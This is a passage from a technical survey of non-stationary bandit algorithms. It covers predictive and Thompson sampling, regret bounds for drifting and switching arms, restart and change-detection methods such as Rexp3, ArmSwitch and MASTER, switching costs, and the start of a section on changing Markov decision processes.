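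With $q=0.99$, even if the second coin lands heads at the next step in the sampled future, its expected reward now is at most 0.51. Predictive sampling therefore always tosses the first coin, which is optimal, and it does the same in the game with many coins.

Liu and colleagues bound the algorithm's regret using predictive information. This is the amount $\Delta_t$ that the rewards at step $t$ add to the forecast of all later rewards, for an observer who has already seen every arm's earlier rewards. With $K$ arms and $\sigma$ as a measure of the noise in the rewards, the regret over $T$ steps is at most

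$$\sqrt{2K\sigma^2\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t}.$$

The benchmark is an agent that knows all rewards from the next step onward and uses them to pick the best arm for the present step. In a stationary bandit, the sum of the $\Delta_t$ stays finite if the unknown reward distribution has finite entropy, so the regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$. In a changing bandit, every step usually adds new predictive information, so the bound grows in proportion to $T$, and the relevant measure is the average regret per step.

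In the two-coin game, there is little predictive information when the second coin almost never changes or changes almost every step. The amount is about 0.005 bits per step at $q=0.001$, 0.21 at $q=0.25$ and 0.00007 at $q=0.99$. The corresponding bounds on average regret are 0.07, 0.46 and 0.008. The bound is very loose in the middle range, where an agent that always tosses the first coin has an average regret of only 0.005 per step, even relative to an agent that can see the second coin's type. When the known coin yields 0.9, the bound implies that predictive sampling beats choosing at random if $q$ is above 0.78, and beats Thompson sampling if $q$ is above 0.85.

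Simulations cover more gradual change. In the first set, each arm's mean payoff $\mu_t$ drifts around a long-run level $c$ according to

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\rho)\,c+\rho\,\mu_t+\text{noise},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines how durable the information is. Predictive sampling's draws have the same average as Thompson sampling's but are less spread out. Take an arm that the agent has not pulled for a long time, with a variance of 1 both for its drifting mean and for the noise in its rewards. The standard deviation of its draw is then 7% of Thompson sampling's at $\rho=0.1$ and 75% at $\rho=0.9$.

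Liu and colleagues ran two-armed bandits for 1,000 steps, with $\rho$ at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for one arm and at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for the other. Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in all 15 combinations. With $\rho$ at 0.1 and 0.9, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 steps, so it wasn't giving up early rewards for later ones.

They then limited payoffs to between 0 and 1 and compared predictive sampling with four other algorithms over 2,000 steps: three designed for changing payoffs and a version of Thompson sampling designed for fixed payoffs. In one test, both arms had $\rho=0.85$ and a long-run level of 0.5. In another, the first arm had a level of 0.65 and changed fast ($\rho=0.1$), while the second had a level of 0.55 and changed slowly ($\rho=0.99$). Predictive sampling earned the most in both. In the second test, it pulled the slow arm less often than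 the three algorithms designed for changing payoffs. In the run that Liu and colleagues examined closely, it pulled the slow arm more often when that arm's payoff was high.

Predictive sampling had one advantage in the comparison: it was given the process that generated the payoffs (apart from the limits on rewards), while the three competing algorithms designed for non-stationary problems were given only summary figures such as the variation budget or the number of changes.

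Further simulations used three arms with rewards of 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 is a logistic (S-shaped) function of hidden quantities that drift in the same way. Predictive sampling has to be approximated here, so the algorithm uses a finite sequence of future rewards and treats them as normally distributed. One hidden quantity had a $\rho$ of 0.1, 0.9 or 0.99, and the other two had a $\rho$ of 0.9. The arms were either independent or linked, giving six settings. In all six, approximate predictive sampling earned more over 1,000 steps than a similar approximation of Thompson sampling. The need for such approximations is a practical weakness, and *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) objects that predictive sampling does not scale efficiently.

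Liu and colleagues also describe a case in which predictive sampling doesn't account for how long information stays useful. An arm's payoff has no noise and takes a new random value every $\tau$ steps. On every step but the last before a change, the next reward equals the current one, so sampling future rewards amounts to sampling the current payoff. Predictive sampling therefore explores exactly as Thompson sampling does on most steps, whether $\tau$ is 3 or 3,000, although what it learns stays useful for far longer when $\tau$ is 3,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lack of noise is responsible but leave the question open.

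### A guarantee for Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling nevertheless has a general performance guarantee under change. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, bound its average regret per step by

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K\bar H},$$

where $\bar H$ is the entropy rate of the best arm. This is the average uncertainty about which arm is best at each step that would remain even if one knew which arm had been best at every earlier step. It is low if the best arm rarely changes or changes predictably.

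The proof combines two facts. At each step, the square of Thompson sampling's expected regret is at most $2K\sigma^2$ times the information it gains about the best arm. The total information it gains over the horizon is at most the entropy of the full sequence of best arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) derived bounds of this kind from the entropy of a single best arm. Liu and colleagues' bound has the same form but uses information about future rewards instead of information about the best arm.

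In Min and Russo's analysis, the difficulty of the problem depends on how often the best arm changes, not on how often payoffs change. They give the example of a news site with 25 article slots, where each article lasts $\tau$ visits on average before a new one replaces it. Some slot changes every $0.04\,\tau$ visits on average, but the best slot changes only about every $0.54\,\tau$ visits. Similarly, if all arms rise and fall together, their payoffs can vary greatly without making the problem harder. In simulations with two arms, the regret of Thompson sampling depended on how fast the arms moved relative to each other and hardly at all on how fast they moved together.

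If the best arm changes every $\tau$ steps on average, the guarantee is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{K/\tau}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. Min and Russo also construct bandits on which no algorithm can do much better. (The worst-case theorems for switching bandits give similar rates.)

This doesn't contradict the two-coin example, because the guarantee is very weak when change is fast. With $q=0.99$, the best coin changes with probability 0.495 at every step, and the bound allows an average regret of 0.83. An agent that could see the second coin's type would earn 0.995 per step, so Thompson sampling's regret is 0.25. That is well within the bound but 50 times the regret of always tossing the first coin. With $q=0.0001$, the bound is 0.023, and Thompson sampling's regret is about 0.003.

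Min and Russo say that exploration can be futile when the best arm changes too quickly to follow. They suggest giving the algorithm a less ambitious target, such as the best sequence of arms with a limited number of switches, or a sequence that changes arms only when the current one falls behind by more than a set amount. At each step, the modified algorithm pulls each arm with the probability that it is the target sequence's arm for that step. The algorithm's performance guarantee is relative to the target sequence and depends on how much information about the environment that sequence requires.

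In one of their examples, each arm's payoff is a fixed part plus a fluctuating part. Very fast fluctuations are as unpredictable as noise, but ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to track them. A version that targets only the arm with the best fixed part eventually settles on that arm. In the two-coin game, the long-run averages are 0.99 and 0.5, so an algorithm with this target would always toss the first coin.

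### How often to look again

The two-coin game also shows how the best amount of monitoring depends on the speed of change. After a tails, the best policy waits some number of steps before starting another trial. For several replacement probabilities, the table gives this waiting time and the average rewards over a long horizon, both calculated from the rules of the game.

| $q$ | Best wait after a tails | Trials per 10,000 steps | Best average reward | Predictive sampling | Thompson sampling |
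|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never returns | one trial in all | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 8.5 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| 0.005 | 380 | 18 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| 0.01 | 675 | 13 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| 0.99 | never tries | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.745 |

If the second coin never changes, one toss is enough. If it changes slowly, it should be checked more often as the rate of change increases. But faster change also shortens the runs of heads. As $q$ approaches 1/99, these runs barely make up for the reward lost in finding them, so it is best to wait until the chance of heads is almost back to one half before checking again.

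Thompson sampling checks the second coin too often at every positive $q$ in the table. At $q=0.005$, it waits an average of about 25 steps after a tails before tossing that coin again, when it should wait 380. Once $q$ exceeds about 0.0003, it earns less than an agent that never tosses the second coin. Predictive sampling waits about 100 steps at $q=0.005$, which is still too short. It also stops tossing the second coin only when $q$ reaches 1/50, about twice the break-even rate.

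At $q=1$, the second coin amounts to a fair coin toss at every step, and the bandit is stationary again by Liu and colleagues' definition. Monitoring is therefore unnecessary at both extremes. As the rate of change rises from zero, monitoring becomes necessary because a bad arm may have improved. When change is fast enough, monitoring is no longer worthwhile, because the improvement won't last long enough to make up for the reward lost in finding it.

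## Regret theorems for drifting and switching bandits

In the two-coin game, the agent could work out how often to check the second coin because it knew the replacement probability. Regret theorems don't assume that the learner knows such a probability or has the model of how the arms change that predictive sampling requires. They assume only a limit on change, either a variation budget $V$ or a number of changes $S$, and bound the dynamic regret a learner must incur in the worst environment within that limit.

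### Why some loss is unavoidable

Besbes and colleagues derive a lower bound on regret by dividing the $T$ rounds into blocks of $B$ rounds. In each block, one arm has a mean of $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the others have a mean of $1/2$. The better arm is drawn independently at random for each block, so observations from earlier blocks don't help identify it.

The average of $n$ rewards of 0 or 1 is typically off by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so telling the good arm from another takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. With $K$ arms to check, that makes $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If a block is no longer than this, the learner spends much of it on the wrong arms and loses a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon B$. The means move by at most $\varepsilon$ between blocks, so the total movement is at most $\varepsilon T/B$, which has to fit within $V$. Setting $B=K/\varepsilon^2$ and using up the whole budget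 gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon^3T}{K}=V,\qquad \varepsilon=\left(\frac{KV}{T}\right)^{1/3},\qquad B=K^{1/3}\left(\frac TV\right)^{2/3}.$$

The loss over the whole horizon is a fraction of $\varepsilon T$. Every learner must therefore lose at least a constant times

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

in some environment with budget $V$. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and $V=1$, the blocks last 585 rounds and the good arm is better by 0.058. A learner who splits the first half of a block evenly between the arms still has a 16% chance of picking the wrong one, and half of the block is already gone.

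The same construction gives the rate for a limited number of changes. The jumps can now be any size, so only the number of blocks matters. With $S$ changes there are $S+1$ blocks of $T/(S+1)$ rounds, and each costs about the square root of $K$ times its length. The total is

$$(S+1)\sqrt{\frac{KT}{S+1}}=\sqrt{K(S+1)T}.$$

For $S=0$, the bound reduces to $\sqrt{KT}$, as for a stationary bandit. Ignoring constants, the regret bound in the example with 10,000 rounds is 200 for a single change and 585 for the budget $V=1$. A single jump from 0 to 1 would use up that budget, but it causes less regret than 17 small changes because a learner who is still pulling both arms will soon notice a large jump.

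If the budget $V$ stays fixed as the horizon $T$ grows, the average loss per round goes to zero, though more slowly than in a stationary bandit. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, the total loss does too, so no learner can bring the average loss to zero.

### Forgetting on a schedule

A learner who averages all past rewards gets estimates with little noise, but many of those rewards are out of date. Using only recent rewards makes the estimates more current but noisier. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm, Rexp3, handles this tradeoff by restarting an older algorithm, Exp3, at regular intervals. Exp3 gives each arm $k$ a weight $w_k$ and sets aside a share $\alpha$ of pulls for exploration.

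1. At the start of each block of $B$ rounds, set every weight to 1.
2. In each round, pull arm $k$ with probability $p_k=(1-\alpha)\,w_k/\sum_j w_j+\alpha/K$.
3. After a reward $X$ from arm $k$, multiply $w_k$ by $\exp\left(\alpha X/(Kp_k)\right)$ and leave the other weights alone.

Dividing by $p_k$ corrects for how rarely the learner pulls an arm. An arm with a 10% chance of being pulled gets ten times the credit when the learner pulls it, which makes up for the rounds in which it gets none.

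Within one block, Exp3 loses at most a constant times $\sqrt{BK\ln K}$ compared with the best single arm for that block, even if an opponent chooses the payoffs. That single arm in turn falls behind the best arm of each round by, on average, at most twice the movement within the block. Adding up the blocks and leaving out constants, the regret is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{B}}+BV.$$

Longer blocks shrink the first term, which comes from noise, and increase the second, which comes from stale information. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and $V=1$, the terms are as follows.

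| Block length $B$ | 50 | 200 | 518 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise term | 1,665 | 833 | 517 | 263 | 118 |
| Staleness term | 50 | 200 | 518 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Besbes and colleagues make the two terms equal by choosing $B=(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, rounded up. In this example, blocks last 518 rounds and $\alpha$ is about 0.04, so each arm always has at least a 2% chance of being chosen. The resulting regret matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on $\ln K$. A wrong guess about $V$ has a limited effect. If the learner assumes $V=4$, blocks last about 206 rounds and the sum of the two terms hardly changes. Assuming $V=0.25$ raises the sum by more than half.

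Besbes and colleagues simulated two arms whose means followed opposite sine waves. With the variation budget $V$ fixed at 3, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly like $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew like $\sqrt T$, the measured exponent was 0.92 against a predicted 0.83, so the prediction was less accurate at these horizons (3,000 to 40,000 rounds). They also simulated an environment in which the means changed only in the first third of the rounds. Rexp3 kept restarting after the changes stopped, because its restart schedule does not depend on the observed rewards.

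Another way to forget is to let old observations fade or drop out continuously. Upper confidence bound algorithms, or UCB, pull the arm with the highest sum of its average reward and an allowance for uncertainty. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed a discounted version in 2006. Garivier and Moulines analyzed it in 2011 together with a sliding-window version, which uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. If arm $k$ had $N_k$ pulls in that window, with an average reward of $\hat\mu_k$, sliding-window UCB pulls the arm with the largest

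$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min(t,\tau)}{N_k}},$$

where $\xi$ is a constant slightly above 1/2. Discounted UCB replaces the count and the average with faded ones. If $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor,

$$N_k=\sum_{s<t}\lambda^{t-s}\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_s=k\},\qquad \hat\mu_k=\frac1{N_k}\sum_{s<t}\lambda^{t-s}X_s\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_s=k\},$$

and the allowance becomes $2\sqrt{\xi\ln n/N_k}$, where $n$ is the sum of the faded counts.

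Both versions keep checking neglected arms without a fixed schedule. When the learner neglects an arm, its pulls drop out of the window or fade, so $N_k$ falls and the allowance grows until the learner pulls the arm again. Suppose one of two arms is worse by 0.2 and $\xi=0.6$. With a window of 1,000 rounds, the learner pulls the worse arm about 60 times in every 1,000 rounds. Without a window, it would pull that arm about 110 times in the first 10,000 rounds, and the pulls would become rarer over time.

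Garivier and Moulines set the window length $\tau$ in proportion to $\sqrt{T\ln T/S}$ and the forgetting factor $\lambda$ to $1-\tfrac14\sqrt{S/T}$. With four changes in 10,000 rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.995, and a reward from 200 rounds ago counts for 37% of a new one. The regret then grows like $\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithms, as long as the gaps between arms don't shrink as the horizon grows. Each window then needs only a few dozen monitoring pulls. If the gaps can be too small to distinguish from noise, each window adds about $\sqrt{K\tau}$ to the regret, and even with the best $\tau$ the total grows like $(SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, point out that in problems more general than these bandits, fixed restarts, fixed windows and fixed forgetting factors all do no better than a $T^{2/3}$ rate, even when $S$ is known.

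Exp3.S, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, avoids this. It never erases its weights, but it keeps any of them from becoming too small. In the version that Zhang (2026) uses in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, the learner pulls arm $k$ with probability $q_k$ and treats a reward of $X$ as a loss of $1-X$. It divides the loss of the pulled arm by that arm's probability to get $\hat\ell_k$, sets $\hat\ell_k$ to 0 for the other arms, and updates

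$$q'_k=\frac{q_k\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_k}}{\sum_jq_j\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_j}},\qquad q_k\leftarrow\left(1-\frac1T\right)q'_k+\frac1{KT}.$$

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, no probability ever falls below 0.00005. If the arm at this floor becomes the better one, its odds have to grow by a factor of about 20,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.9. When the arm is better by $d$, the logarithm of its odds rises by about $\eta d$ per round, so recovery takes about $9.9/(\eta d)$ rounds. The learner loses $d$ in each of them, which comes to about $9.9/\eta$ whatever the size of the change. A higher learning rate $\eta$ makes recovery cheaper but makes the learner react more to noise. The bound has one term for each effect:

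$$\frac{(S+1)\ln T}{\eta}+\eta KT.$$

The best $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{(S+1)KT\ln T}$, which is the lower bound apart from the logarithm and holds for gaps of any size.

### Finding changes instead of assuming them

To tune any of these algorithms, the learner has to know $S$ or $V$. The learner could instead test for changes and restart only when it finds one. A typical test splits an arm's rewards since the last restart at every possible point, compares the averages before and after each split, and reports a change when the difference is too large to be noise. To avoid frequent false alarms over $T$ rounds, the test needs about $\ln T/d^2$ rewards from after a change of size $d$ to report it.

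If the learner spends a share $p$ of all rounds on checking the $K$ arms in turn, these rewards take $K\ln T/(pd^2)$ rounds to arrive. When a neglected arm has become better by $d$, the delay costs $K\ln T/(pd)$. With $S$ such changes, the total loss is about

$$pT+\frac{SK\ln T}{pd},$$

and the best $p$ makes this proportional to $\sqrt{SKT\ln T/d}$. But the best $p$ again depends on $S$, and small changes need much longer tests than large ones.

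According to *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022), AdSwitch was the first algorithm to come close to the $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$ rate without knowing $S$. Auer and colleagues published it for two arms in 2018, and a version for any number of arms soon followed. The algorithm cycles through the arms that might still be the best and sets an arm aside once the rewards show that it can't be. It occasionally tests the arms it has set aside, and when it finds a change, it restarts with all the arms.

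Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues build on this in an algorithm called ArmSwitch, whose testing schedule shows how a learner can watch for changes of every size at once. Let $s$ be one plus the number of restarts so far. In every round, for every discarded arm and every $\varepsilon$ in the list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the algorithm starts a test with probability

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{s}{KT}}.$$

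The test lasts for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, enough to detect a difference of about $\varepsilon$, and ends early if the arm is clearly worse. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and no restart yet, tests of 4 pulls start every 283 rounds on average and tests of 64 pulls every 1,131 rounds. The learner therefore loses about 141 in reward before a suitable test begins, whether an arm has become better by 1/2 or by 1/8. Tests become more frequent after each restart, because an environment that has changed often is likely to need more monitoring.

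### Which changes count

The regret bound for ArmSwitch depends only on changes in the best arm, like Min and Russo's guarantee for Thompson sampling, but it needs no probability model of those changes. With $S^*$ such changes, ArmSwitch has regret of about $\sqrt{K(S^*+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $S^*$.

This makes the statistics harder, because payoffs can now keep changing between the changes that count, so the learner can't compare arms by averaging rewards from different rounds. ArmSwitch pulls candidate arms at random and compares their estimated total rewards over the same rounds, correcting for each arm's probability of being pulled. If one arm's total is clearly lower than another's, it must have been worse in at least one of those rounds, so it wasn't the best arm throughout. When this is true of every arm, the best arm has changed, and the algorithm restarts.

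Even some changes of the best arm are too small to matter. Suk and Kpotufe, working independently in 2022, counted only what they call significant shifts. An arm becomes unsafe once its total loss relative to the best arm over some stretch of $n$ rounds reaches about $\sqrt{Kn}$. A significant shift happens when every arm has become unsafe since the last one. Suppose two arms with means of 0.50 and 0.51 swap places every 100 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the best arm changes 99 times, and the $S^*$ rate is about 1,400. But a learner who stays with one arm loses only 50, well below $\sqrt{2\times10{,}000}\approx141$, and neither arm ever becomes unsafe. Because there is no significant shift, Suk and Kpotufe's rate is the same as for a stationary bandit.

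### MASTER and its thresholds

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, adapts an existing learning algorithm for stationary environments to non-stationary ones. Applied to a UCB algorithm, it achieves regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{(S+1)T},\, V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, without requiring $S$ or $V$ as inputs. The method also extends to MDPs.

MASTER runs copies of the base algorithm on several time scales. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, one copy covers the whole block. The block also contains 16 slots of 64 rounds, and each slot gets its own copy with probability 1/4, the square root of 64/1,024. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the arm and learns from the result, while the longer ones pause. A new copy starts with no data, so it tries every arm again. Short copies can detect only large changes, but those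 are the most important to detect quickly.

The algorithm restarts completely when either of two tests detects a change. Rewards much higher than the algorithm's optimistic estimate trigger the first test, a sign that some arm has improved. Rewards far below the estimate trigger the second, a sign that conditions have worsened.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, object that these tests can't detect anything at realistic horizons. The test for a shortfall needs a gap between two averages of at least

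$$\frac{18\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\delta$, which is below 1, is the allowed probability of error. For the test for improvements, 54 replaces the 18. At 10,000 rounds, the shortfall test needs a gap of more than 23, but rewards between 0 and 1 can never produce a gap above 1. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum horizon at 1.24 billion rounds in the most favorable case, and at 143 billion for a two-armed bandit with the settings that Wei and Luo propose. The 1.24 billion comes from the stricter test. The same calculation with 18 gives about 80 million rounds for the shortfall test alone, which is still far too many for most uses.

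Below these horizons, MASTER amounts to restarting at random times. Its regret bound is also uninformative for all horizons up to $4\times10^{14}$, because it exceeds $T$, the largest possible regret. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of switching bandits, algorithms that restarted after a standard change-detection test consistently did better than both MASTER and random restarts.

The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which describes how regret grows as the horizon goes to infinity, nor does it show that MASTER's regret is as large as its bound allows. The tests could use lower thresholds, but the proof would then no longer apply. The theorem gives no reason to prefer MASTER to a simpler detector for a problem with a million rounds.

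### Monitoring when rewards have no noise

Much of the loss so far comes from noise, which makes good and bad arms hard to tell apart. Zhang's *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* separates this part from the cost of monitoring. Let $Q$ be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance of any arm. The smallest regret that a learner who knows $Q$ and $V$ can guarantee is, up to one logarithm and never more than $T$,

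$$K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQVT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\left(V,\sqrt V\right).$$

For two arms, 10,000 rounds and $V=1$, the third term is 368 when the reward variance is at its maximum. Cutting the variance by a factor of 100 reduces it to 79. The last term, which accounts for monitoring, is 141 at any noise level, including zero.

With noiseless rewards, the best policy pulls each arm once at the start of every stretch of $H$ rounds, then plays the best one for the rest of the stretch. The initial pulls add at most $KT/H$ to the regret, and outdated choices add at most $2HV$. In the example, the best $H$ is 100, and each part adds at most about 200. When the variation budget is small, the learner can skip some of these pulls. If no mean can move by more than 0.05 in total, an arm that starts at 0.3 will never overtake one that starts at 0.6, so the learner can drop it after one pull.

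A learner who doesn't know whether rewards will change has to decide how often to check. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0.25 but may jump to 0.75 at an unknown time and stay there. The learner checks the second arm with a fixed probability in each round and switches to it for good if it has improved. The learner's expected losses over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

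| Probability of a check | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if nothing changes | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Loss if the jump comes at the worst time | 1,580 | 250 | 48 | 251 |

Zhang proves that on bandits of this kind no policy can improve on the trade-off by more than a constant factor, even temporarily. In particular, no learner can keep its loss close to zero when nothing changes and also near $\sqrt T$ when something does. Seznec and colleagues quote an earlier bound in the same direction, but random checks show that a learner can reach the limit.

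### Static and dynamic regret together

A learner that accepts regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ when nothing changes has some room to monitor for changes. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, ask whether such a learner can also achieve the best possible dynamic regret. The two goals seem to require different amounts of exploration. The learner can explore in about one round out of $\sqrt T$ and keep static regret near $\sqrt T$, but the best dynamic regret requires about $\sqrt S$ times as much exploration.

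Against an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices, no learner can achieve the best static regret and the best dynamic regret at once. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other usually gives 0 and sometimes 1. The opponent switches the second arm back to 0 as soon as the learner finds it giving 1, so the learner loses reward by searching and gains almost nothing. Qian and Wei show that the product of static and dynamic regret is then at least of order $ST$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and 16 changes, a static regret of 100 implies a dynamic regret of at least 1,600. A learner concerned only with dynamic regret could achieve 400.

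The conflict disappears if the payoffs can't depend on the learner's choices. Suppose the 10,000 rounds are divided into 100 stretches, and in each the second arm pays 1 during one spell of at most 50 rounds. In any stretch, the learner can stay on the first arm, or it can check the second arm in a tenth of the rounds and follow it while it pays. With a spell of 50 rounds, staying loses 25 against the best arm of each round. Checking loses at most 10, so it earns at least 15 more than staying. That surplus offsets the losses from stretches in which checking finds nothing. If there are no spells, the learner can stop checking without missing anything.

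The learner doesn't know in advance which case it faces, so Qian and Wei mix the two strategies using Blackwell approachability, a method from the theory of repeated games, to keep both kinds of regret within the target bounds. Their general algorithm must be given the number of changes and requires noiseless rewards.

In September 2026, *Toward Optimal Switching Regret* removed both restrictions for payoffs that can't react to the learner's choices. Its algorithm has regret within logarithmic factors of $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ for every $S$ at once, where $S$ is now the number of times the benchmark changes arms. The algorithm starts with Exp3.S at a low learning rate. In about half the rounds, chosen at random, it holds Exp3.S fixed while a set of smaller learners try moving some probability to other arms. Each of these learners is responsible for one interval of time. Once their trials have brought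 enough improvement, the algorithm restarts Exp3.S at twice the learning rate. It doesn't need to estimate the number or timing of the changes.

This doesn't contradict the trade-off for the two arms above, because the guarantee for $S=0$ allows a loss of $\sqrt{KT}$. The bound is also far from practical, because it contains a factor of $(\ln T)^4$, which is about 7,200 at 10,000 rounds. Even if the unstated constant is 1, the bound for two arms falls below $T$ only after about 600 billion rounds.

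### Settling for a good enough arm

Some learners only need an arm that is good enough. For example, a shop may only want a supplier who delivers at least 90% of orders on time. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, count a loss only when the chosen arm's mean is below a fixed threshold, and assume that some arm is always above it. Let $L=S+1$ be the number of stationary segments.

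With $L=1$, a simple rule keeps the total expected loss below a constant, however long the horizon. After pulling each arm once, the learner plays the arm with the best average if that average reaches the threshold, and a random arm otherwise. But earlier rewards can keep an arm's average high after the arm gets worse. If an arm is 0.2 above the threshold for 5,000 rounds and then falls to 0.2 below it, its average stays above the threshold for another 5,000 rounds, which adds 1,000 to the loss.

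A single change is enough to rule out a constant loss for every learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two arms, one at a distance $d$ above the threshold and the other at a distance $d$ below, that swap places at unknown times. The smallest possible loss is then of order

$$\frac{L\,\ln(d^2T/L)}{d}.$$

The logarithm comes from the risk of false alarms. A good arm will sometimes have a run of bad results, and although the chance of such a run falls exponentially with its length, a longer horizon offers more opportunities for one. A learner that abandons an arm after a short bad run will often leave a good arm, so it has to wait for a run whose length grows like $\ln T$. When the arm really has declined, the learner loses reward while it waits.

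The algorithm that matches this rate, up to constants, tries the arms in turn until one is clearly above the threshold and then stays with it. It checks the arm's average reward over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and moves on when any of these averages is clearly too low. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the arm falls to 0.2 below the threshold, moving on takes about 1,900 rounds at a horizon of 10,000 and about 3,700 at a horizon of 100 million.

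While the algorithm stays with an arm, it never samples the others, because missing a better arm doesn't count as a loss and a decline in the current arm shows up in the rewards it collects. Lowering the goal in this way reduces the loss from at least $\sqrt T$ to $\ln T$ for a fixed number of changes. The loss can even be constant, regardless of the number of changes, if one arm always stays above the threshold and no good arm becomes bad.

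### Arms that stay available

These theorems all concern restless arms, so past pulls affect the future only through what the learner knows. Besbes and colleagues can therefore analyze each block separately and add up the losses, because a restart discards information but doesn't reduce the rewards available afterward. The lower bounds imply that a learner must monitor the arms for changes to achieve low dynamic regret, but it has no reason to preserve options, since its pulls can't remove any.

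Some bandit models let past choices limit which actions are available later, but regret can be defined so that it doesn't count the resulting loss. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies actions described by lists of features, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights drift. The set of available actions can depend on the past. For example, a website may stop showing an advertisement to a visitor who has already seen it a set number of times. Hu and colleagues restart their learner in blocks and reach the $T^{2/3}$ rate for a known drift budget, while earlier UCB-type methods reached $T^{3/4}$.

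Their benchmark in each round is the best action still available. By this measure, the diner who hands in her meal card when the café improves has no regret. When the café later gets worse, the canteen is no longer available to her, so the benchmark excludes it. A learner can therefore have low regret of this kind even if it has given up an option it should have kept.

Switching costs add a limited form of irreversibility to the bandit. Suppose the learner loses 1 unit of reward whenever it changes arms. Tracking the best arm is then no longer optimal, even for an agent that knows every payoff. If another arm is temporarily better by 0.1 per round, the learner loses 2 units by switching to it and back, so the move is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than 20 rounds.

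The fee also makes it harder for a learner to find out which arm is better. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, 2014) shows that even static regret must then grow like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, instead of $\sqrt T$. In its construction, the payoffs of two arms wander up and down together, with one always ahead by $\varepsilon$. A learner who stays on one arm sees the wandering but can't tell whether its arm is the better one. To find out, it has to switch about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. It either pays the fees for these switches or loses $\varepsilon T$ by not knowing which one is better. The two losses are equal at $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$, or about 464 for 10,000 rounds. A learner can come close to this rate by running Exp3 on blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds and keeping to one arm within each block.

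The fee also limits the value of keeping an option open. The learner can switch from any arm to any other for a fee of 1, so being on the wrong arm can reduce its future reward by at most 1 compared with a learner who has the same information and is already on the right arm. But the diner without a meal card cannot pay to return to the canteen, so her loss can grow for as long as the canteen remains the better place.

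## Regret theorems for changing decision processes

In an MDP with a finite diameter $D$, a learner can move from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most about $D$ in reward along the way. The regret theorems for changing MDPs assume either a finite diameter or that the learner returns to a starting state at regular intervals.

### A benchmark made of snapshots

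As the dynamic benchmark for an MDP, Cheung and colleagues use

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t^*,$$

where $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the rewards and transition probabilities of step $t$ lasted forever. Dynamic regret is this sum minus the learner's expected total reward.

The sum can differ from what the best policy would earn. Suppose that on each step, a courier at one of two depots, North and South, can wait or drive to the other. On odd steps, only a trip from North to South earns 1, and on even steps, only a trip from South to North does. If the conditions of any one step lasted forever, every second trip would earn nothing, so $\rho_t^*$ is always 1/2. But a courier who starts in North and keeps driving earns 1 on every step, twice the benchmark.

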